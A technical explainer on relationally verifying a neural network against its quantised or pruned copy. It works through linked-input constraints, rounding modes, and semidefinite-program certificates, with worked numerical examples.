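# Relational Verification of Two Neural Networks with Linked Inputs

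## Two networks, linked inputs and what a certificate says

Relational verification of two neural networks means proving how their outputs compare over a whole set of inputs, whereas ordinary verification proves a property of one network. A typical pair is an original network and a copy that takes less compute to run, and the proof bounds how far apart their outputs can be on those inputs.

The two networks may receive different inputs. For example, a copy running on a small chip may get a rounded version of the original's input, which differs slightly from that input but is completely determined by it. Two inputs that cannot vary independently are *linked inputs*, and the relation between them is the *input link*. The link can be an exact rule (the second input is the first one, rounded) or only a limit on how far apart the two inputs can be. An *output-difference certificate* for networks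 f1 and f2 is a proof that f1(x1) and f2(x2) differ by at most a stated amount for every pair of inputs x1 and x2 that the link allows.

Much of the demand for such proofs comes from compression. Engineers shrink networks to fit phones, sensors and vehicles, where memory and energy are scarce. Zhang, Song and Sun note in *QEBVerif* (2022) that Tesla's self-driving chip stores all of a network's data and weights as 8-bit integers. Compression often reduces accuracy on test data only slightly, but that doesn't show whether the compressed network stays close to the original on untested inputs.

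### Networks and their compressed copies

The methods apply mainly to feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through the layers in one direction. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and applies an activation function. The usual activation is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero. For a network with L hidden layers, weight matrices Wᵏ and bias vectors bᵏ, the computation is

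z⁰ = x

zᵏ⁺¹ = ReLU(Wᵏzᵏ + bᵏ), for k = 0, …, L − 1

f(x) = Wᴸzᴸ + bᴸ

If no neuron's sum changes sign, f is linear plus a constant, and two such functions are easy to compare. Neurons whose sum is positive for some permitted inputs and negative for others make the comparison difficult.

Quantisation replaces real numbers with values on a coarse grid, so that they need fewer bits. The grid usually consists of fixed-point numbers, which are integers divided by a power of two. A format with Q bits in total and F fractional bits has grid spacing Δ = 2^(−F), called the *quantisation step*. In a signed format, the integers run from −2^(Q−1) to 2^(Q−1) − 1. Zhang and colleagues multiply a number by 2^F, round to the nearest integer and then clamp, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With four bits, two of them fractional, the grid runs from −2 to 1.75 in steps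 of 0.25, so 0.9 becomes 1 and 3.1 becomes 1.75. Rounding changes a number by at most Δ/2, but clamping can change it by any amount.

Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, use truncation toward zero instead:

q(s) = sign(s) · Δ · ⌊|s|/Δ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to an integer. With Δ = 0.25, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and −0.9 becomes −0.75, and the error always stays below Δ. (Their text calls this "floor" rounding, which would send −0.9 to −1, and their printed formula has Δ upside down. The version above is the one that fits the rest of their analysis.) They leave clamping out, on the assumption that the hardware has enough bits to avoid it.

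How much of the network is quantised also matters. *Weight-only quantisation* changes only the stored parameters, while *full quantisation* also covers the input and the hidden values. In a three-layer toy network, Zhang and colleagues found a largest output error of 0.044 with quantised weights and 0.067 with everything quantised, so a bound proved for weight-only quantisation can be false for the fully quantised network. Li, Drummond and Duncan quantise the parameters and the input but keep exact hidden values.

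Pruning, the other common form of compression, sets the least important weights or neurons to zero. If it deletes neurons outright, the two networks no longer have the same shape, and methods that compare them neuron by neuron have no counterpart for the deleted neurons. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) solves this by replacing each deleted neuron with a dummy neuron whose value is zero.

### Why average accuracy is no substitute

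People usually check that a copy is faithful by measuring its accuracy on a test set. But a copy can match the original's accuracy and still get different items right, because the items that only the copy gets wrong are offset by those that only the original gets wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting these changed answers, which it calls "flips".

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, worked out how much two models with the same accuracy can differ in which items they get right. Suppose both models have accuracy α, and let p be the share of items that both get right. Then a share α − p goes from right to wrong between the first model and the second, an equal share goes from wrong to right and cancels it in the accuracy, and both models fail on the remaining 1 − 2α + p. None of these shares can be negative, so p can lie anywhere between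 max(0, 2α − 1) and α. Two models with 60% accuracy may both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the items.

In practice, a compressed model can match its baseline's accuracy while getting different items right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons, each of a compressed language model with its baseline on one task. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but got different sets of items right in 128 of those 145. These models are far larger than any for which a worst-case certificate exists, but items gained and items lost cancel out in the accuracy in the same way at any size.

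Counting flips removes the cancellation but not the more basic limitation that a test set contains finitely many inputs. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) points out that statistical evidence can raise confidence about most inputs but cannot prove anything about all of them. A certificate covers every point in a region, including those between the test inputs.

Li, Song and Li agree that accuracy is inadequate for safety-critical systems, but they find the worst-case requirement too strict for many uses, because a single rare input is enough to prevent certification. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't distinguish a copy that deviates from the original on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. This is a good argument where occasional errors are tolerable, but it is weaker for a collision-avoidance system, where an adversary may choose the input or a rare one may occur by chance.

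### ε-equivalence, soundness and completeness

The basic worst-case property is *ε-equivalence*. In the definition that Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) use in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, two networks are ε-equivalent on a set X if

‖f1(x) − f2(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

where the double bars stand for a chosen measure of the size of a vector. The set X is often a *box*, in which each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. For linked inputs the condition has to hold for every permitted pair (x1, x2) instead of every single x. The property concerns the numbers that come out of the networks; whether two classifiers choose the same class is a different property, top-1 equivalence.

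The direction of the link affects what ε covers. Li, Drummond and Duncan start from a full-precision input x1 and truncate it for the copy, so their bound includes the loss from truncation at every real x1 in the box. Zhang and colleagues start from the copy's integer input and divide it to get the original's input, so their bound covers only the finitely many inputs on the grid and not the real values between them.

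A verification method is *sound* if it never certifies a false bound, and *complete* if it certifies every true bound when given enough time. Fast methods tend to be sound but incomplete. They rely on a *relaxation*, a simpler set that contains all the networks' true behaviours and perhaps some impossible ones. A bound that holds on this larger set also holds for the networks. A bound that fails on it may still hold for the networks, because the behaviour that violates it may be impossible. Zhang and colleagues' tool therefore starts with a quick analysis that returns "proved" or "unknown", then passes the unknown cases to an exact but slow solver, which makes the combination complete.

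Deciding ε-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as Teuber and colleagues recall, so every known complete algorithm can need exponential time in the worst case. Verifying a single network is also hard, even if it is quantised. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that checking whether some permitted input leads to an output that satisfies given linear inequalities is NP-complete for a quantised network, just as it is with exact arithmetic.

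They also stress that every addition and multiplication can round or overflow on real hardware, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may fail on the device. A certificate is therefore sound only for the arithmetic it models. Li, Drummond and Duncan's certificate treats the hidden values as exact real numbers, so its guarantee does not extend to a chip that rounds them.

### The similarity problem

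Li, Drummond and Duncan put quantisation and pruning into one general statement, which they call the neural network *similarity problem*. Given two networks and a set of permitted pairs, find non-negative numbers γ, γ1, γ2 and γx, as small as possible, such that every permitted pair satisfies

‖f1(x1) − f2(x2)‖² ≤ γ + γ1·‖x1‖² + γ2·‖x2‖² + γx·‖x1 − x2‖²

Here ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean length. The constant γ is the part of the bound that remains when both inputs are zero, and a difference in biases alone can make it positive. The coefficients γ1 and γ2 let the bound grow with the size of each input, which suits two networks that multiply the same input by different weights. The coefficient γx measures how strongly a difference between the inputs can affect the difference between the outputs.

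Lowering one of the four coefficients may raise another, so the user assigns each a weight, and a semidefinite program (a type of convex optimisation over matrices) minimises the weighted sum. To get a single ε, one substitutes the largest permitted values of the three squared lengths into the result and takes the square root.

Different choices of the second network and the link give the familiar cases, with q for quantisation and p for pruning:

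| Case | Second network | Input link |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | W2 = q(W1), b2 = q(b1) | x2 = q(x1) |
| Pruned copy | W2 = p(W1) | x2 = x1, if both get the same data |
| Two runs of one network | W2 = W1, b2 = b1 | for example, a limit on the size of x1 − x2 |

When the two inputs are equal, the γx term vanishes and only the size of the input matters. The opposite extreme is one network run on two inputs. If a bound with only the γx term holds in that case, the distance between the outputs is at most √γx times the distance between the inputs, so √γx is a Lipschitz constant, the standard measure of a function's sensitivity.

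Li, Drummond and Duncan ran experiments on random networks with one hidden layer. When they compared unrelated networks on unlinked inputs, γx averaged about 15 and γ about 1.7. When they compared networks with their own quantised copies, γx averaged zero to four decimal places and γ about 2.4. A likely reason is that a constant can cover the effect of a gap that never exceeds Δ, so the gap needs no separate coefficient.

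### One weight, with and without the link

The smallest useful example has one weight and no activation. The original network is f1(x1) = 0.9·x1, with x1 in [−1, 1]. Truncating toward zero with step 0.25 changes the weight to 0.75 and the input to x2 = q(x1), so the copy computes f2(x2) = 0.75·x2.

If the link is ignored, x1 and x2 range independently over [−1, 1]. The outputs then differ most at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, by 0.9 + 0.75 = 1.65. No real input produces that pair, because truncation never turns 1 into −1.

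To use the link, split the difference into two parts:

0.9·x1 − 0.75·x2 = 0.15·x1 + 0.75·(x1 − x2)

The first part is the weight error multiplied by the input, and its size is at most 0.15. The second is the input error multiplied by the quantised weight, and its size is below 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The size of their sum is therefore below 0.3375, about a fifth of 1.65. No smaller bound is valid, because as x1 approaches 1 from below, x2 stays at 0.75 and the difference approaches 0.9 − 0.5625 = 0.3375. At x1 = 1, x2 jumps to 1 and the difference drops to 0.15.

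The same example gives a concrete solution of the similarity problem. For any numbers a and b, (a + b)² ≤ 2.25a² + 1.8b². With the two parts of the split as a and b, this becomes

(f1(x1) − f2(x2))² ≤ 0.050625·x1² + 1.0125·(x1 − x2)²

so γ1 = 0.050625, γx = 1.0125 and the other two coefficients are zero. Inserting |x1| = 1 and a gap of 0.25 gives 0.3375² again. A bare constant, γ = 0.3375² ≈ 0.114, is just as valid for linked pairs and has the same worst case, but it is much looser for inputs near zero.

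### What subtracting two ranges loses

Computing each network's output range with an existing single-network tool and subtracting the ranges can give a loose bound on the difference, because it pairs the largest output of one network with the smallest output of the other even when no single input produces both. In the one-weight example, the ranges are [−0.9, 0.9] and [−0.75, 0.75], so subtraction gives a loose bound of 1.65. Paulsen and colleagues give a starker example with the functions 2.1x and 2x on [−1, 1]. Subtracting their ranges gives ±4.1, while the true difference, 0.1x, never exceeds 0.1 in size.

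Keeping x as a symbol until the end solves the problem for linear functions. It stops working once a ReLU can be on for some inputs and off for others, because the older tools then replace the symbolic expression with a numerical range, which loses the link to x. Paulsen and colleagues tested this by comparing a network with itself. DeepPoly could not prove the two outputs equal, even to within a tolerance, however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. Their method, which tracks the difference from layer to layer, took less than a second. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through a similar comparison of two copies by hand, and the tracked difference is exactly [0, 0].

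Much of the experimental evidence comes from two test problems, ACAS Xu and MNIST. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks that advise a pilot on avoiding another aircraft. Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and 300 hidden neurons, and outputs a score for each of five actions. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Networks trained to recognise the digits have 784 inputs, one per pixel, and ten outputs, one per digit.

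Subtracting separately computed output ranges can give tighter error bounds than tracking differences layer by layer, at least on some ACAS Xu networks. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) analysed ten of these networks and their fully quantised copies separately, using sets that keep track of linear dependencies within each network, and subtracted only at the end. When each input could move by 3/256 either way, their error ranges averaged 1.4 wide, compared with 8.5 for QEBVerif, which tracks differences layer by layer. At 13/256, QEBVerif's ranges were narrower, averaging 74 compared with 112. All of these input regions surround a single point, so the input range at which QEBVerif becomes tighter may differ for other points.

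The one-weight example suggests how separate analysis can give a tighter bound on a small region. Let x1 vary only between 0.5 and 0.55. Truncation then gives x2 = 0.5 throughout, so the copy's output is fixed at 0.375, while the original's lies between 0.45 and 0.495. Subtracting gives the exact range of the difference, 0.075 to 0.12. The split into two parts, using only the fact that the gap between x1 and x2 is below 0.25, gives an upper bound of 0.27.

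## Writing the link between inputs as quadratic constraints

The bound of 0.27 in the last example is loose because it uses only the size of the rounding error and not the rounded value. A solver can use a fact about the link only if it is written as an inequality. The semidefinite program of Li, Drummond and Duncan takes such facts as *quadratic constraints*, inequalities of degree two that every permitted pair of inputs satisfies. Adding a redundant constraint slows the program without tightening the bound. If a constraint is false for the device's rounding, the program can produce a false certificate.

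### One coordinate in a box

Suppose that a single input x must lie between l and u. This amounts to two linear limits, u − x ≥ 0 and x − l ≥ 0, and their product combines them:

(u − x)(x − l) ≥ 0

The product is nonnegative inside the range, where neither factor is negative, and negative outside it, where exactly one factor is. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas proved in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) that one such inequality per coordinate describes a box of any dimension exactly. The same inequality can also bound hidden values. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) multiplies it out and applies it at every layer.

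To build a proof, the program multiplies each constraint by a non-negative number, its *multiplier*, and adds up the results. It can also add any square, because a square is never negative. A new constraint is therefore useless if it already equals a sum of older constraints, with non-negative weights, plus a square. The linear limits are an example:

(u − l)(x − l) = (u − x)(x − l) + (x − l)²

The right-hand side is the box constraint plus a square, so the separate limit x ≥ l is redundant in a program that already has the box constraint. The same is true of x ≤ u.

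### Two inputs that share a box

When both inputs range over the same box, Li, Drummond and Duncan write the box constraint for x1 and for x2 and then add two joint constraints, one on the sum and one on the difference:

(2u − x1 − x2)(x1 + x2 − 2l) ≥ 0

(u − l)² − (x1 − x2)² ≥ 0

The sum constraint keeps x1 + x2 between 2l and 2u. The difference constraint keeps x1 and x2 no further apart than the width of the box. Each constraint has one multiplier per coordinate, so for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the two add 1,568 unknowns to the program.

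Both contain the product x1·x2, which the separate box constraints lack, so they look as if they tie the inputs together. But they can be rewritten:

(2u − x1 − x2)(x1 + x2 − 2l) = 2(u − x1)(x1 − l) + 2(u − x2)(x2 − l) + (x1 − x2)²

(u − l)² − (x1 − x2)² = 2(u − x1)(x1 − l) + 2(u − x2)(x2 − l) + (x1 + x2 − u − l)²

In both cases the right-hand side is twice each box constraint plus a square. For example, with l = 0, u = 1, x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.7, the doubled box terms are 0.32 and 0.42. The squares are 0.25 and 0.01, so the right-hand sides are 0.99 and 0.75, which equal the left-hand sides.

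Neither joint constraint can tighten the program. If a proof gives the sum constraint a multiplier τ, we can set that multiplier to zero and raise both box multipliers by 2τ. This proves the same bound, because it only adds τ(x1 − x2)², which is never negative, to the remainder. The same substitution works for the difference constraint. It also works when the boxes have different widths, but with weights other than 2.

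The joint constraints alone would be a poor replacement for the box constraints. For l = 0 and u = 1, they allow every pair in a tilted square that contains the unit square and has twice its area.

Redundancy of this kind has appeared before in single-network verification. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) proved that a family of added product constraints already followed from the program's semidefinite constraints, so adding them would only increase the running time.

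### Mixed products

The products that do help combine a limit on one input with a limit on the other:

(u − x1)(x2 − l) ≥ 0  (x1 − l)(u − x2) ≥ 0

(u − x1)(u − x2) ≥ 0  (x1 − l)(x2 − l) ≥ 0

Every pair in the box satisfies all four inequalities, because no factor is negative there. These are the McCormick inequalities from optimisation. Watanabe, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Characterization of When SDP-RLT Strengthens RLT for Bilinear Terms*, derive them the same way, by multiplying the bounds in all four sign combinations and replacing x1·x2 with a new variable.

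That every pair in the box satisfies them doesn't make them redundant for the program, which can only use sums of constraints and squares. Take l = 0 and u = 1, and suppose that

(1 − x1)x2 = α·x1(1 − x1) + β·x2(1 − x2) + S

with α and β non-negative and S a quadratic that is never negative, inside the box or outside it. At x1 = x2 = 0 all the other terms vanish, so S is zero there. Since that is its minimum, S has no linear terms. Matching the linear terms on the two sides then forces α = 0 and β = 1, which leaves S = x2² − x1·x2. But this equals −1 at x1 = 2, x2 = 1, so no such α, β and S exist.

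With the box constraints alone, the best the program can do is

(1 − x1)x2 = ½x1(1 − x1) + ½x2(1 − x2) + ½(x1 − x2 − ½)² − ⅛

which proves that (1 − x1)x2 is at least −⅛. The true minimum is 0.

Multiplied out, the sum constraint is the sum of the two box constraints and two of the mixed products, (u − x1)(x2 − l) and (x1 − l)(u − x2). The difference constraint contains the other two mixed products. Each of these constraints forces its two mixed products to share a multiplier, whereas imposing the products separately lets their multipliers differ. A program with the box constraints and all four mixed products is therefore never looser than one with the sum and difference constraints, and it can be tighter.

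A semidefinite relaxation replaces the product x1·x2 with a new variable limited only by the relaxation's constraints. For x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.7, the true product is 0.14. With the box constraints alone, the new variable can take any value from about −0.043 to 0.323. The mixed products narrow that range to between 0 and 0.2.

For a single coordinate of x1 and the matching coordinate of x2, the boxes can't tighten the relaxation any further. Qiu and Yıldırım (2023), in *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs*, cite Anstreicher and Burer's result that the semidefinite relaxation with box constraints and mixed products is exact if and only if there are at most two variables. Khajavirad (2026), in *Tight semidefinite programming relaxations for sparse box-constrained quadratic programs*, notes that adding the triangle inequalities, which each involve three variables,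 doesn't close the gap at three variables. An explicit description of the three-variable case in the original variables remains an open question. A pair of networks has far more than three variables, so mixed products on the inputs cannot make the whole certificate exact.

Dropping the semidefinite condition and keeping only the mixed products, which are linear once x1·x2 has its own variable, would reduce computation but can loosen the bounds. Watanabe and colleagues show when the condition matters for programs with products of different variables but no squares. In a graph with a point for each variable and a line for each product that occurs, the semidefinite condition adds nothing if there are no closed loops, and otherwise it always excludes something. The graph has many loops when every coordinate of x1 is multiplied by every coordinate of x2. For r coordinates on each side, they construct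 an objective whose bound without the semidefinite condition is more than √(r/2) times the bound with it. For two 784-pixel images, that factor is more than 19, though they built the objective to show the gap.

A general method from Fazlyab and colleagues produces mixed products automatically by multiplying any list of linear limits in pairs, with a separate multiplier for each pair. With one coordinate per network, there are four limits and so six pairs, which are the two box constraints and the four mixed products. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of limits. Two ACAS Xu networks with five inputs each have 20 limits and 190 pairs, which is manageable, but two MNIST networks have 3,136 limits and about 4.9 million pairs. Keeping only the mixed products between matching pixels reduces that to four per pixel, or 3,136 in total.

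### The constraints for a quantised input

Everything so far also holds for two inputs that vary independently. The link x2 = q(x1) enters through a limit on the rounding error:

Δ² − (x1 − x2)² ≥ 0

This constraint has the same form as the difference constraint, with Δ in place of the width of the box, but it is much tighter. On [−1, 1] with Δ = 0.25, the difference constraint allows a gap of 2 between the inputs, and the new one allows 0.25. The new constraint rules out the pair x1 = 1, x2 = −1, which produced the loose bound of 1.65 in the one-weight example. Li, Drummond and Duncan also give an example with Δ = 0.25, where the bound loosened when they dropped x2 = q(x1).

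Their full set of constraints for the quantiser has four members. For a number s and its quantised value q(s), they are

- the sector constraint, q(s)·(s − q(s)) ≥ 0, which for s ≠ 0 means 0 ≤ q(s)/s ≤ 1
- the lower line, q(s) ≥ s − Δ
- the upper line, q(s) ≤ s + Δ
- the product of the two lines, Δ² − (s − q(s))² ≥ 0

All four constraints hold for truncation toward zero. Control engineers use the same quantiser for signals that pass through digital hardware. *Anti-windup-like Compensator Synthesis for Discrete-Time Quantized Control Systems* (Alsamadi, Ferrante and Tarbouriech, 2022) bases a stability proof on only two of them, the sector constraint and the product of the lines.

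These two are enough here as well. The lines are redundant once the program has their product, for the same reason that a linear limit is redundant next to a box constraint:

2Δ(q(s) − s + Δ) = [Δ² − (s − q(s))²] + (q(s) − s + Δ)²

The sector constraint narrows the range of possible q(s), most of all when s is close to zero. Ferrante, Gouaisbaut and Tarbouriech (2020), in *On Sensor Quantization in Linear Control Systems*, point out that this quantiser turns everything smaller than one step into zero. For s = 0.1 and Δ = 0.25, the product of the lines alone allows any q(s) from −0.15 to 0.35. Adding the sector constraint narrows this range to 0 to 0.1, and the true value is 0. For s = 0.9, the two constraints together allow 0.65 to 0.9, and the true value is 0.75.

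### Which rounding the constraints fit

Other hardware may round down (floor) or to the nearest grid value, and not all four constraints hold there.

| Constraint | Truncation toward zero | Floor | Round to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector, 0 ≤ q(s)/s ≤ 1 | holds | fails for negative s off the grid | fails; the upper limit must be 2 |
| Lower line, q(s) ≥ s − Δ | holds | holds | holds, even with Δ/2 |
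| Upper line, q(s) ≤ s + Δ | holds | holds, even as q(s) ≤ s | holds, even with Δ/2 |
| Product, Δ² − (s − q(s))² ≥ 0 | holds | holds | holds, even with Δ²/4 |

Floor moves negative numbers away from zero. With Δ = 0.25 it sends −0.05 to −0.25, a ratio of 5, and the ratio grows without limit as s approaches zero from below. No wider sector can fix this. What does hold for floor is that the error is one-sided, s − q(s) lying between 0 and Δ, which gives

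(s − q(s))(Δ − s + q(s)) ≥ 0

This is stronger than the product of the two lines and can replace it.

Rounding to nearest can also move a number away from zero, but by at most half a step. The ratio q(s)/s is largest at s = Δ/2, which rounds to Δ if ties go away from zero, giving a ratio of exactly 2. The sector constraint then becomes q(s)·(2s − q(s)) ≥ 0, or equivalently s² − (s − q(s))² ≥ 0. This means the rounding error is never larger in magnitude than the number itself, which holds because zero is on the grid, so the nearest grid value is at least as close to s as zero is.

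Using the wrong sector can produce a false certificate. Suppose the original network outputs its input s, the copy outputs q(s), and s lies between −0.1 and 0. The sector constraint places q(s) between s and 0, so the program can certify a difference of at most 0.1. That bound is correct for truncation toward zero, because q(s) is then 0 over the whole range. But a chip that uses floor rounds s = −0.05 to −0.25, a difference of 0.2. The mistake is easy to make because Li, Drummond and Duncan call their rounding "floor" in the text. It is harmless if the inputs are never negative, as with pixel brightness, because floor and truncation then agree.

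### When the copy's input leaves the box

Quantisation can also move x2 out of the box it should share with x1. With Δ = 0.25 and a box from 0.3 to 0.9, truncation turns 0.3 into 0.25 and rounding to nearest turns 0.9 into 1, both outside the box. Truncation keeps x2 in the box if the box contains zero, and all three kinds of rounding do so if both ends of the box lie on the grid.

In other cases x2 needs its own box, from q(l) to q(u). This box is valid for all three kinds of rounding because none of them reverses the order of two numbers. It can also make the bound much tighter. For x1 between 0.5 and 0.55, truncation reduces x2's box to the single point 0.5. The output difference in the one-weight example is then 0.9·x1 − 0.375, and the upper bound falls from 0.27 to 0.12, which is exact.

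Clamping is a more serious problem for the gap constraint. The four-bit format described earlier ends at 1.75, so 3.1 is clamped to 1.75, leaving a gap of 1.35 even though Δ is only 0.25. *Disturbance-to-State Stabilization and Quantized Control for Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2017) defines a quantiser with an error limit that applies only inside a stated range. Anyone who uses Li, Drummond and Duncan's constraints should therefore first check that the box for x1 lies within the format's range. The sector constraint still holds after clamping, since 1.75/3.1 is between 0 and 1.

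If larger inputs can occur, the constraints must describe the clamp itself. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, fit quadratic inequalities to sample points of a relation between two numbers, then keep only those they can prove over the whole range of interest. Five constraints were enough to describe clamping to [−1, 1] for inputs between −5 and 5.

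Such tailored constraints can be much tighter than general-purpose ones. In tests on random networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation, Khalife and colleagues found that the general-purpose constraints gave output ranges 38.7% to 94.8% wider. But the tailored program was slower, averaging 378 seconds on the largest networks, which had 384 hidden neurons, compared with 17.6 seconds for the general-purpose one. They didn't try a rounding staircase, which seems a natural next case because it consists of finitely many flat pieces on any bounded range, and their method accepts relations of that kind. Nobody knows yet how much tailored constraints would help there.

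### Quantised copies, bounded differences and shared perturbations

A quantised copy is one of three common kinds of input link. In a *bounded-difference* link, x2 may be any input within distance δ of x1. In a *shared perturbation*, the same unknown p is added to several known inputs, as when one camera fault brightens two images equally. The table compares the three kinds for a single coordinate with x1 = 0.6.

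| Link | Relation | Possible values of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy, Δ = 0.25 | x2 = q(x1), truncating toward zero | 0.5 |
| Bounded difference, δ = 0.25 | \|x1 − x2\| ≤ 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Shared perturbation of 0.5 and 0.7 | x1 = 0.5 + p, x2 = 0.7 + p | 0.8 |

For a bounded difference, the constraint δ² − (x1 − x2)² ≥ 0 describes the link exactly. For a quantised copy, the same constraint with δ = Δ is a relaxation, because it allows an interval where there is only one value. The bound from a program that uses nothing else about q therefore holds for every copy whose input error is at most Δ. This bound is looser, but it is valid for all three kinds of rounding, which is useful if the engineer doesn't know which one the chip uses.

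*Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for the whole network. It bounds the largest gap between the original network and any quantised version whose inputs, parameters and activation values stay within a given maximum "quantisation diameter". The guarantee covers a finite dataset rather than the infinitely many inputs in a box.

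The number of constraints also depends on how one measures the difference between the inputs. A limit on each coordinate gives one constraint, and one multiplier, per coordinate. A limit on the Euclidean length of x1 − x2 gives a single constraint, δ² − ‖x1 − x2‖² ≥ 0, with one multiplier. This is a case of what Fazlyab and colleagues call an ellipsoid. The two kinds of limit allow different changes. If each of 784 pixels can change by δ, the Euclidean length can reach 28δ, but a single constraint with that limit would also allow one pixel to change by 28δ.

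The direction of the link can remove the gap. If the link maps the copy's grid input to the original's input, as in Zhang and colleagues' tool, it is x1 = x2 in common units, and there is no rounding error to bound.

A shared perturbation also gives an equation. If x1 = c1 + p and x2 = c2 + p, then x1 − x2 = c1 − c2 for every p. It is best to substitute the expressions for x1 and x2 into the program, which leaves p as the only unknown however many inputs there are. Treating the inputs as independent can allow pairs that no shared p produces. In the table's example, if p lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the two inputs always differ by exactly 0.2, but independent boxes around 0.5 and 0.7 allow a difference of up to 0.4. If both runs use the same weights W, the weighted sums in the first layer also differ by a fixed amount, W(c1 − c2), but after the first ReLU the difference can depend on p.

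## Proving a bound with a semidefinite program

Valid constraints certify the claimed bound if they add up to it when weighted by suitable multipliers. A semidefinite program searches for these multipliers. It needs constraints on the activations as well as the inputs, because the hidden layers lie between the linked inputs and the output difference.

### The S-procedure

Suppose we want to prove that (f1(x1) − f2(x2))² ≤ γ for every permitted pair, and that the quadratic functions q1, …, qm are non-negative for every permitted pair. The *S-procedure*, a standard tool from control theory, looks for non-negative multipliers λ1, …, λm such that

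(f1(x1) − f2(x2))² − γ + λ1·q1 + … + λm·qm ≤ 0

for all values of the variables, permitted or not. If such multipliers exist, the bound holds. For a permitted pair, every term λi·qi is at least zero, so the rest of the left-hand side is at most zero.

Requiring the inequality to hold for all values of the variables makes it easy to check. Any quadratic function can be written as vᵀMv, where v is the column of variables with a 1 at the end and M is a symmetric matrix. The function is never positive if and only if M has no positive eigenvalue. The entries of M depend linearly on γ and the multipliers, so minimising γ subject to this condition is a semidefinite program.

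The S-procedure is sound but incomplete. With several constraints, there may be no multipliers that prove a true bound. For example, (1 − x1)x2 ≥ 0 holds on the unit square, but the best lower bound the S-procedure can prove from the box constraints alone is −⅛.

### The one-weight example as a certificate

In the one-weight example, the outputs are 0.9·x1 and 0.75·x2, with x1 in [−1, 1] and a gap between the inputs of at most 0.25. Two constraints are enough:

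1 − x1² ≥ 0  0.0625 − (x1 − x2)² ≥ 0

Give the first the multiplier 0.050625 and the second 1.0125, and claim γ = 0.11390625, which is 0.3375². Then

(0.9x1 − 0.75x2)² − γ + 0.050625(1 − x1²) + 1.0125(0.0625 − (x1 − x2)²) = −0.028125(3x1 − 4x2)²

The constants cancel, since 0.050625 + 1.0125 × 0.0625 = 0.11390625, leaving the negative of a perfect square. The matrix M for the variables (x1, x2, 1) has eigenvalues −0.703125, 0 and 0. Anyone can check the whole certificate by multiplying out, without trusting the solver that found it.

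The bound has no slack because the square vanishes when 4x2 = 3x1, and the pair that the true worst case approaches, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.75, satisfies this equation. Other multipliers give valid but looser bounds. For example, 0.045 and 1.125 prove γ = 0.1153, so the difference is at most 0.3396.

These two multipliers are the coefficients γ1 and γx from the earlier solution of the similarity problem. Depending on the user's weights on the four coefficients, the program either keeps a term such as 1.0125·(x1 − x2)² in the bound or uses the gap constraint to turn it into part of the constant γ.

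### Constraints for the activations

For networks with hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues replace the activation functions with constraints on their inputs and outputs, which gives a relaxation of the network.

Li, Drummond and Duncan extend this to two networks. In the table, s is a neuron's weighted sum and z is its output. Primed letters are the same quantities for another neuron, which may be in the other network.

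| Property | Constraint | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | z(s − z) ≥ 0 | ReLU, tanh |
| Slope between 0 and 1 | (z − z′)[(s − s′) − (z − z′)] ≥ 0 | ReLU, tanh |
| Positivity | z ≥ 0 | ReLU |
| Positive complement | z − s ≥ 0 | ReLU |
| Complementarity | z(z − s) = 0 | ReLU |
| Cross products | z(z′ − s′) ≥ 0 and z·z′ ≥ 0 | ReLU |

Positivity, positive complement and complementarity together describe a ReLU exactly, because they require z to equal either 0 or s and to be at least as large as both. Complementarity is an equation, so its multiplier can have either sign. It also makes the sector constraint redundant.

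The cross products hold whenever each neuron satisfies its own constraints, but they still help for the same reason the mixed products on the inputs do.

The list leaves out one product, (z − s)(z′ − s′) ≥ 0, which is also valid because neither factor is negative. It isn't redundant, because none of the other activation constraints contains this product on its own, and a square that contains it also contains the squares of the factors, which nothing in the list can cancel. Adding this constraint to the two-network program might therefore tighten the bounds.

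### How the link passes through a layer

Take matching neurons in the two networks, with sums s1 and s2 and outputs z1 and z2. The slope constraint multiplies out to

(z1 − z2)[(s1 − s2) − (z1 − z2)] = z1(z2 − s2) + z2(z1 − s1) − z1(z1 − s1) − z2(z2 − s2)

Complementarity makes the last two terms zero, which leaves the sum of two cross products. For example, s1 = 0.4 and s2 = −0.1 give z1 = 0.4 and z2 = 0. The expression in the slope constraint is then 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.04, and the cross products are 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and 0.

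A program with both cross products therefore doesn't need the slope constraint for ReLUs, and Li, Drummond and Duncan's ReLU matrix has no separate term for it. The cross products can also give tighter bounds, because each has its own multiplier, whereas the slope constraint applies one multiplier to both. A tanh network has no such cross products and relies on the slope constraint.

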